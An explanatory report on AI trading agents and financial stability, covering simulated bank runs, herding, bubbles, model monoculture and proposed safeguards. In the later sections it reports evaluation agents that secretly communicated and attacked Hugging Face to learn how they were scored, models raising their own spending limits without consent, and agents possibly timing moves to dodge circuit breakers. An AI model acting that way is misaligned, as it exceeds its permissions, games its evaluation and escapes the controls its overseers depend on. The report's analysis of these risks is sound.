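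Anand and colleagues trained the Q-learning investors for 500,000 rounds and repeated the training 25 times. For the other type of investor, they described the fund to DeepSeek's R1 model in 30 separate queries, and did this three times.

Both the Q-learning investors and the language models left weak funds and stayed in strong ones. In the middle range, the Q-learning investors all switched from leaving to staying at a θ of about 0.56, the point at which staying becomes worthwhile if every other investor is equally likely to stay or leave. The language models made different choices in this range, even though every query contained the same instructions. Some copies assumed that the others would settle on the best joint outcome and stayed, while others assumed random choices or the worst case and left.

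Anand and colleagues then made θ the probability that the investments pay off. If they fail, investors who stayed get nothing. The average payoff from staying is the same as before, so investors who care only about the average should not change their behaviour. The language models did not change theirs, but the Q-learning investors left en masse at values of θ up to about 0.85, even though from about 0.76 upward staying pays better on average whatever the other investors do.

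The cause is the hot stove effect. Jerker Denrell and James March took the name from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will afterwards avoid cold ones too. If θ is 0.8 and nobody has left, staying is worth $1.60 on average, and a program that has learned this will stay. The learning rate is 0.1, so each failure cuts the estimate by a tenth, and five in a row bring it down to $0.94, below the certain $1 from leaving. Five straight failures happen about once in 3,000 tries, but 30 investors make a great many tries over half a million rounds.

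The program now leaves and stops gathering evidence that staying is profitable, except through increasingly rare random choices. Its departure also makes staying less valuable for the others. Once all the others have left, staying is worth only $1.05 on average, and a single failure is enough to drive out the last investor.

The size of the effect should depend on the learning rate. At 0.01, the rate that Dou and colleagues used, it would take 47 failures in a row to bring an estimate of $1.60 below $1. The runs happened even when leaving was not perfectly safe. When Anand and colleagues let the fund run out of cash, so that the last people in the queue got nothing, the Q-learning investors kept leaving until θ reached about 0.95.

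This is essentially the same error that made the speculators trade too little. In both experiments, bad luck drives programs away from a risky action and they never correct the mistake. The speculators avoid large orders, which cost their rivals money, so both gain, whereas the fund investors avoid staying in the fund, which would help the others, so everyone loses. Anand and colleagues call the first result "win-win" and the second "lose-lose".

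The language models coordinated much better when each investor saw its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ. With θ at 0.55 and readings within 0.05 of the truth, all 30 investors assumed that the others would leave if their readings fell below some cutoff. They reasoned alike, but their readings differed, so 16 left and 14 stayed. Noisy readings made the Q-learning investors leave more often than theory predicts, but did not cause a full run.

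Some of the models recognized this problem as a "global game", a standard topic in economics, so they may have remembered the textbook answer. Anand and colleagues argue that the earlier split rules this out, since models repeating a known solution would have agreed. Their argument is reasonable for the case without private readings, but it doesn't cover the case with them, where the models did agree.

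### Language models that ignore the crowd

Traders herd when they set aside their own information to follow other traders. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026) repeats with AI models an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino ran with finance professionals in 2009. News makes an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades and the current price, and chooses to buy, sell or do nothing. Hansen and Lee ran each version with 32 simulated traders in four sessions of eight rounds, and averaged the answers of four models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro).

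| Share of decisions that fully followed the private signal | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| The market maker knows that there is news | 45.7% | 61.0% |
| The market maker is unsure whether there is news | 50.9% | 97.4% |

Following the signal is always best in the first version. In the second, the market maker suspects that earlier trades were random and adjusts the price too little, so copying those trades can be profitable. The professionals sometimes copied them, but the language models never did, which cost them money.

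In one round, the earlier traders had bought four times, sold once and passed once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 received a bad signal, reasoned that this meant a value of 30, and sold. But four purchases and one sale leave three net signs of good news, and the bad signal cancels only one. The remaining two each multiply the odds by 7/3, which gives odds of 49 to 9, or an 84% chance that the asset is worth 100. Hansen and Lee, who also allow for a few random traders, put the value at 83, so buying was the profitable choice.

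When Hansen and Lee instructed the models to make the profit-maximizing decision, 47% of decisions became profitable herding, and the average expected payoff roughly quadrupled. They conclude that AI traders might make bubbles less likely, though people can lead them to herd. This conclusion is too favorable to the models, because their independence came from failing to use the trading history, and traders that overlook useful information would not obviously stabilize a market.

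Colour associations also affected the models' trading. The models followed their signals 99% of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad. When the colours were swapped, they followed their signals only 51% of the time and traded in the wrong direction in a quarter of decisions.

### Language models that inflate bubbles

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) found much more familiar behaviour. They tested 14 language models in a type of market that has produced bubbles among human volunteers since the 1980s. In some sessions, 20 copies of one model traded with one another for 20 rounds. In others, 12 agents running one model traded with 12 running another.

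Each agent began with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earned 5% interest a round, and a share paid a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0, an average of 0.7. A share was therefore worth 14, the amount of cash that earns 0.7 a round. A buyout at a fixed price after the last round kept that value constant, and any agent could calculate the value from the instructions.

Bubbles still formed. The agents expected recent price rises to continue and, like human investors, tended to sell shares that had gained and keep those that had lost. During bubbles, they wrote in their notes about chasing momentum and riding the bubble. Bubbles were significantly smaller when prompts discouraged such habits and larger when prompts encouraged them.

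The rules made it easy for a bubble to start. Agents couldn't sell short, so an agent that estimated the price was too high could only sell its four shares. The market also opened with 25 units of cash for every share, far more than buyers needed to pay 14 per share.

### The prompt, the model or the market

Hansen and Lee's agents ignored other traders, while Ouyang and Sui's chased them. Studies also disagree about bubbles. Ouyang and Sui adapted their design partly from *LLM agents do not replicate human market traders* (2025), by Thomas Henning, Colin Camerer and others. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) also cites that paper.

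Some of the disagreement probably comes from the artificial markets, which gave the agents different things to go on.

| Experiment | Private information | What the language models did |
|---|---|---|
| Anand and colleagues, first version | None | Disagreed about what the others would do |
| Anand and colleagues, with readings | A noisy reading of the fund's strength | Used a common cutoff |
| Hansen and Lee | A signal that is right 70% of the time | Mostly followed the signal |
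| Ouyang and Sui | None | Extrapolated from recent prices |

Agents that received a private number reasoned from it. Those without one had to guess what the others would do, and they either disagreed or relied on past prices. If this explanation is right, language models would herd least when each has private information, and AI advisers that all read the same news would herd more than the models in Hansen and Lee's study. But the experiments used different models, so the pattern may be a coincidence.

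Prompts affect the models' decisions. Besides testing the instruction that produced herding, Hansen and Lee assigned the models different personalities in the version where following the signal is always best. Models playing a human followed the signal in 90% of decisions, and models playing a robo-adviser did so in 54%. By contrast, Anand and colleagues' results stayed qualitatively the same when they rewrote the prompt once without the story about a fund and once without equations.

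Inputs other than instructions can also influence a model's choices. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) showed models irrelevant pictures before they chose between a safe asset and a risky one. Cheerful pictures raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points, but the models' stated estimates of the odds hardly changed, so checking those estimates would not reveal the effect.

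Hansen and Lee's four models were all more than a year old when the results were presented in June 2026. This is a serious problem, and they warn that their findings may not hold for later models. A newer model that works out the odds correctly without special instructions would herd more, because herding is often the right answer in their second version. Newer models may also be more alike. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) cites research suggesting that models' internal representations converge as the models grow, so that they make the same mistakes.

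Tests on real price data do not settle these questions. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 studies that measured the results of trades chosen by language-model systems. Only 47 explicitly accounted for transaction costs, which can wipe out the profits of a strategy that trades often.

### Many clients, few models

If AI agents start from shared models, their errors may not cancel out as independent errors do. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, which estimates that today's AI investment advisers amount to about two independent opinions, gets that figure from the formula

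N = 1 / {(1 − h) × [ρ + (1 − ρ) × H]}

Here h is the share of an adviser's opinion that reflects the individual client, and ρ is the share of the rest that all models have in common. H, the sum of suppliers' squared market shares, measures market concentration and equals 1 for a monopoly. With h at 0.4, ρ at 0.48 and H at 0.66, N is 2.0. Splitting the market among countless suppliers would bring H close to zero but raise N only to 3.5, because all models would still have part of their opinions in common. A monoculture, a population that mostly runs on the same or similar models, can therefore persist however many new suppliers enter the market.

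The simulated market has 20 shares, whose underlying returns come from 8,312 days of American price history. The advisers' opinions are mostly random numbers with the correlations above, and none of the advisers are language models. Many also follow automatic risk rules. One rule cuts a client's holdings when prices become volatile, so if the client's volatility target is 12%, the program sells half the shares when volatility reaches 24%. Another rule halves the holdings after a 15% loss.

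Concentration in a few models led to crowding in individual shares but did not worsen market-wide selling. It made the failure or hacking of one supplier about 5.7 times as damaging as in a diversified market. Market-wide selling depended on how many investors used the advisers and how quickly the risk rules acted. Always-on advisers caused 1.47 to 1.90 times as much extreme selling as advisers with identical opinions that reviewed each client every 21 trading days.

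Varying the risk rules between clients, spreading sales over several days and capping the advisers' share of trading cut extreme selling by 63%, while using more suppliers changed extreme selling by 0.2%. In a replay of the 2020 crash, advisers managing 10% of the market would have deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage points.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) argues mathematically for a bleaker conclusion, that agents using the same model carry a common risk that remains no matter how many agents there are. Both papers conclude that adding agents does not add independent opinions, but they differ on how the shared opinion affects the market. The simulated opinions mostly favour some shares over others, whereas a shared belief that all shares were about to fall would hit the whole market. The reassuring result may therefore reflect how the simulated opinions arise.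 The finding on risk rules is more solid because it matches what Thurner and colleagues found when every lender tightened at once.

### Project Logos

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, is building a simulated market with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. *Project Logos* (2026) will place asset managers that run on language models alongside managers that follow fixed rules, and compare how the two groups divide money among investments under controlled conditions.

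The BIS project's aims include finding out what makes the agents' decisions similar, whether stress amplifies the similarity, and whether interventions can change it. BIS plans to produce a proof of concept and a report, and the project was still under way in June 2026. It could help settle the conflict over herding and bubbles if it runs the same models with and without private information. But it concerns how managers allocate portfolios, so it is unlikely to reveal much about collusion between fast traders.

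## What carries over to AI agents

Project Logos will study agents that manage simulated portfolios, but financial firms already use AI agents for real work. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out a series of actions without a person approving each one. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Denton (2025) recalls that a *Washington Post* journalist's agent, OpenAI's Operator, bought a dozen eggs for $31 without asking him first. Trading programs have spent other people's money unsupervised for two decades, so their record may help anyone deciding how much freedom to give agents.

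### How much freedom firms give agents

The best figures come from a survey of British financial firms that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), most of the detailed results, including those on agents, come from 105 firms that answered the full survey. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives this breakdown.

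| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

The shares add up to 150% because one firm can run several kinds of agent. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, treats the 80% as the share of firms with agents of any kind. On either reading, few firms give agents much freedom, and 2% of 105 firms is about two. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. The survey covers only the firms that took part, so it is a rough guide to the whole sector.

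In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, judged that the use of AI agents in systemically important functions remained limited. It had taken a similar view in April, when it also warned that the risks could rise rapidly (Bruce (2026), *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told a conference in June that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research (Breeden (2026), *Agents of change*). Hardly any AI agents trade in markets now, so the record of algorithmic trading is relevant to what they might do there later.

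Outside the banks, AI agents already make many small payments. *Bankansturm in Minuten?*, an article on the German cryptocurrency news site BTC-ECHO, cites the data firm Chainalysis's count of more than 138 million AI-triggered transactions on one payment protocol. Most were tiny payments for computing power or access to AI models.

### The precedent that central bankers see

Breeden worries that agents which respond in the same way to the same event could make markets more volatile in a crisis, especially if their objectives have drifted from what their owners or the public want. Supervisors then have to ask whether each firm uses its models properly and whether they can observe and contain the agents' combined behaviour. The Financial Policy Committee added in November that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each one worked as intended. Similarly, many quant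 funds cut their positions for sensible reasons in August 2007.

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee, made the argument more fully in *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). He imagines a neural network that estimates what assets are worth and trades when its estimates differ from market prices. If it beats human traders, investors move their money to it and the humans leave, as happened to the traders, including Hall, who used to compete to react first to economic data. Once firms agree on the best way to build such a network, nobody has a financial reason to fund a different one. Funds would also borrow more as their returns shrank, like quant funds before August 2007. Hall, who began trading in the mid-1990s, compares this future with the enthusiasm for mathematical trading that ended with the near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management in 1998.

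He also imagines a network that predicts other traders' orders and ignores fair value. It could learn that it earns most in unstable markets, and so push prices further whenever a shock hits. Nobody would notice this on ordinary days. The planning speculators in the earlier simulations did something similar when they built up a bubble and sold into it.

Hall describes his expectation of more correlated trading as an intuition. He concedes that networks with different data, settings and time horizons could be as varied as human traders, and he thinks AI might make markets more diverse at first and less diverse later. In a second speech, in November 2026, he stressed that the underlying problem is old, since people have always delegated work to others who may pursue different aims. Legal 500 reports that he called the present a "new age of delegation" and did not advocate new regulations. Jakubowski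 (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Hall also saw a threat to liquidity.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, has warned that even legitimate agents, acting at great speed for ordinary customers, could accelerate a bank run, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. Suppose a bank has £20 billion of deposits and can pay out £3 billion at short notice. A rival raises its interest rate by half a percentage point, and agents looking after 15% of the bank's deposits notice within minutes. They switch banks without any panic, because a customer with £10,000 gains £50 a year. Together they withdraw £3 billion, and the bank cannot pay the next customer who asks.

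Computer scientists have reached similar conclusions. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' incentives. Agents that share a goal can fail to coordinate, agents with opposed goals can end up in conflict, and agents can cooperate when people would prefer them to compete. The group lists selection pressures and destabilising dynamics among the conditions that make such failures more likely. In finance, the growth of leverage among competing funds is an example of the first, and the spiral of forced sales is an example of the second. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect agents that trade with one another to form an economy of their own. They think that, on the present course, this economy will be unplanned and its troubles will spread easily to the human economy, much as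 selling in the E-mini spread to shares within minutes in 2010.

### Many agents, few models

According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), Barr argues that traders who use a few AI models trained on overlapping data could respond to new information in the same way. This monoculture argument depends on both how many firms use the same model and how often different models make the same mistake.

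Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 76% of the financial firms it surveyed used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. In the British survey, the three largest suppliers accounted for 54% of firms' relationships with model providers. Both surveys measure concentration. Many firms use several suppliers, which would protect them if the suppliers' models erred independently.

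Different language models don't seem to make independent errors. Elliot Kim, Nikhil Garg and two colleagues compared more than 350 of them in 2025. On one set of test questions, when two models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, random errors would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

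This weakens the obvious safeguard of having other models check an agent's decision. Suppose a firm asks three models and follows the majority, and each model is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If half of each model's errors are shared by all three, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time. Three copies of one model, given identical inputs and making identical errors, would be wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single copy.

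Even if two firms' models make the same error on a test question, their agents won't necessarily make the same trade, because the firms give them different instructions and data. But the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of the group, which advises British regulators, noted that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies can produce correlated failures even where the underlying models differ. The members also discussed how little control firms have over changes that suppliers make, often at short notice. A supplier's faulty update could reach every customer on the same day, whereas Knight's faulty installation affected one firm.

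The clearest case so far of similar agents acting together occurred in July 2026, when agents built by OpenAI, during a cybersecurity evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the evaluation scored them, more than to steal the answers.

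These agents came from one developer and faced the same kind of test, so they all faced the same temptation. About 500 nevertheless stayed out of the attack, which shows that similar agents do not always act together. The agents also communicated through a message board, whereas the funds in August 2007 did not need to communicate to hurt one another. Nobody has repeated the episode with agents from several developers, or without the message board, so there is no way to tell how much the agents' similarity mattered and how much their messages did. In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cited "recent incidents" as evidence that both individual agents and groups of them are hard to control.

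### What markets have that other settings lack

A market combines the actions of all its traders into a price that everyone can see. Knight Capital's error showed up in prices within the hour, and rivals profited by trading against it. An AI agent that gives customers bad advice or adds a subtle flaw to a company's software may produce no visible signal for months, and no rival earns money by correcting it. Much of the loss may also fall on people who had no say in whether the agent was used.

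A trading program can also do little besides place, change and cancel orders, so a limit on its orders covers almost everything it does. Denton points out that an agent with money can hire people, buy computing power or advertise, and that GPT-4 hired a human worker in 2023 to solve a CAPTCHA. Some of what an agent can do, such as publishing a customer's medical records, can't be reversed the way an exchange can cancel a bad trade.

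AI agents can also have more in common than the quant funds of 2007 did. Those funds held similar positions, but each had its own staff, code and lenders. Agents built on one model share all its flaws. Hall describes how researchers made a neural network confidently label a panda a gibbon by changing the image too slightly for people to notice. If thousands of agents ran on that network, the same change could mislead all of them.

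Markus Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton, rejects the comparison most firmly. In a paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole conference (Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*), he argues that letting AI agents make decisions is neither a modern form of ordinary delegation nor "more sophisticated algorithmic trading". He bases this on what he calls asymmetric understanding, meaning that agents can learn how people think and respond, while people cannot translate an agent's decision rule into concepts they have. An employer who suspects a human trader can at least ask questions and understand the answers, but in his view nobody could even tell if an agent's aims were wrong.

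Hall and Brunnermeier therefore disagree about which safeguards to rely on. If Hall is right that delegating to agents is an old problem, then audits, contracts and managers' personal liability should mostly work. If Brunnermeier is right, an audit would find nothing, and protection has to come from keeping agents out of some markets. He presents this as a scenario to prepare for, and the evidence so far does not settle the disagreement. Agents are easier to investigate than trading programs in one respect, because they often write out their reasoning and a developer can rerun the same model on the same inputs. After the Flash Crash, researchers had only the trades to study. But an agent's written reasons may not be what drove its choice.

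### Limits and halts

American brokers must check orders before they reach an exchange, and Knight failed because its checks came before the faulty router rather than after it. An equivalent for agents would check payments, messages and software changes at the point where they leave the agent. Denton suggests that people register the wallets their agents control, and that authorities limit what the wallets can buy and how much they can spend.

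The agent must not be able to change the limit. In a study by Cornell Tech and Yale researchers, reported by BTC-ECHO, nine of ten AI models could raise their own spending limits on one company's digital wallets without a person's consent. Hall has suggested training trading models on the regulators' rule book and testing whether a model values compliance or only avoids getting caught. Breeden has asked whether agents' objectives could include public goals such as stability. Both ideas are worth trying, but the wallet result suggests that they should supplement an external limit.

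Limits on individual agents also do little to limit their total. If a company runs 10,000 agents that can each spend £500 a day, together they can spend £5 million a day without any agent exceeding its limit. Knight's router similarly did its damage through many small orders. So the company needs a limit on the whole group, and a supervisor may need one across companies. Orders can be measured by size and price, but it isn't obvious what to count for actions other than payments, such as sending emails, where a single line can reveal a secret.

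Barr wants customers to consent to each transaction, according to BTC-ECHO, while Breeden thinks it unrealistic to rely on a person to review every action. Breeden's view is more convincing for routine actions. A Citigroup trader dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click in 2022, and people who approve hundreds of small purchases a day would soon do the same. Consent makes more sense for large or unusual transactions. Denton similarly proposes flagging unusual activity by agents and passing it to a person.

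Breeden has also raised the possibility of guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Members of the Bank's AI consortium thought predefined circuit breakers might suit certain higher-risk uses within firms. Stock exchanges have an obvious trigger, the fall in an index, and a body with the authority to act on it. A bank could use the rate of deposit withdrawals as its trigger, but agents might learn the threshold and move money just before it is reached, as sellers may do before a trading halt. Nobody has proposed a convincing trigger for agents that write software or answer customers.

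A halt is also useful only if something else can do the work in the meantime. Brunnermeier calls for segmented markets that preserve a human fallback. The FCA expects firms to keep fallback options and to understand how far they rely on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Keeping a fallback may be the hardest requirement to maintain, because a firm that has replaced its staff with agents cannot quickly hire the staff back.

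### Switching agents off and tracing them

Hall concluded in 2024 that trading networks need internal stop limits and human oversight with a kill switch, and that the manager who chose to use the networks remains responsible for them. Denton argues that AI agents in general may be difficult to shut down because they may run on several cloud services in several countries, often without a single off-switch. He proposes cutting off their access to money as a kill switch. Most payments pass through a few banks and card networks, which already block transactions to enforce sanctions and rules against money laundering. The authorities could loosen the controls later if fears about agents proved overstated.

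Agents could use cryptocurrency to get around this. Denton replies that most economic activity still runs on ordinary money, so authorities can watch the exchanges where people convert between the two, and that even imperfect blocking would get in the way. The bigger gap is that agents can do harm without a bank account, for example by breaking into a computer system.

Switching off a widely used model would also disrupt every firm that depends on it. Many firms in the British survey described cloud suppliers as critical and hard to replace, and only a minority had tested plans for leaving them. Knight could have switched off its router and lost only its own business for a morning. A regulator who ordered a developer to withdraw a faulty model might interrupt payments, customer service and fraud checks at many banks at once, and would have good reason to hesitate.

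Someone has to know which agent to stop before they can use a kill switch. Knight's staff knew on the morning of the accident that the orders were theirs, and after the Flash Crash, investigators could match every E-mini trade to an account. In the Hugging Face incident, by OpenAI's account, its agents attacked from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

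An equivalent audit trail would record which agent acted, for whom, and with what authority. The Financial Policy Committee said in November that firms would need to establish all three, and Barr has warned that banks may be unable to confirm that a customer authorised an agent. The FCA plans to work with the industry, other regulators and leading AI developers to develop a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. Breeden wants to stop AI firms and payment systems from developing incompatible protocols, which would leave parts of the trail with different companies.

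The FCA has also confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will cover significant AI failures and near-misses. Such reports could be useful, because a regulator that had received one about Knight's smaller accident in October 2011 might have asked about the firm's other systems. The FCA and three other British regulators said jointly on 30 October that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it.

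### Undoing the damage

Exchanges could cancel trades after the Flash Crash because they had a record of both sides and a rule for choosing which trades to cancel. Payments by agents could be reversed in a similar way if someone decides who bears the loss. Breeden identifies disputes and liability for erroneous or fraudulent transactions as one of the main unsettled issues, and the Financial Policy Committee says the same of compensation. If refunds are generous, shops that expect to lose the money may refuse to deal with agents, much as the prospect of cancelled trades can deter buyers in a crash.

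When the damage is to a computer system, reversal means restoring it. Breeden has asked whether key firms should have to keep completely separate backup systems or be able to rebuild core systems from scratch. She has also asked whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions, as Ukraine's banks have prepared to do since 2022. She was discussing cyberattacks, but the same preparations would help after an agent's mistake. They would not help with leaked information. For actions that nobody can reverse, the only protections are a delay or a person's approval beforehand.

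### Competing on cost and speed

The trading record gives some reason to expect that competition among AI developers will reduce safety margins. Customers choosing an agent could face the same problem as hedge fund clients, who may see the harm from thin safety margins only after a crash.

Suppose each task an agent completes is worth £10. A careful agent that stops for approval finishes 80 tasks a day, and a quick one that never stops finishes 100. About one day in 500, the quick agent makes a mistake that costs £150,000. Over 500 days it earns £100,000 more than the careful agent but loses £150,000, so the careful one is the better choice. But a customer who tries both for 60 days has an 89% chance of seeing no serious mistake, and will probably pick the quick one. If half of the £150,000 falls on other people, the quick agent is better for the customer even in the long run.

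So far, financial firms have been more careful than this example would predict. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes three meetings the Bank held with banks and insurers in late 2025, where participants said that cautious risk departments may be delaying the use of AI. They disagreed about whether that was the right amount of caution. In the survey, only about two of 105 firms gave agents broad autonomy. But these firms are regulated and their senior managers are personally accountable for their systems, so they may be a poor guide to how a software company that sells agents to the public would behave.

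The same survey found that human approval and review before launch were common, but ongoing monitoring and periodic review were much less so. Only 24% of firms relied on a deep technical understanding of the systems they had bought, compared with 77% for those they had built. Citigroup had many controls in 2022, but had not reviewed a limit it had loosened two years earlier. The survey can't show whether competition led to weaker controls after launch, because monitoring is also newer and harder to do.

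The race for speed may carry over less than the race to cut costs. Unlike a high-frequency firm, an agent that finishes a report a second after its rival loses almost nothing, and its user may prefer the better report. Agents would face a race like the one in London only when competing for the same scarce thing, such as concert tickets or cheap flights. An agent that paused to check with a person could then lose every time. It is even harder to find out whether AI developers remove safety checks to gain speed than whether trading firms do, because outsiders cannot time an agent's internal checks the way researchers timed orders in Stockholm.
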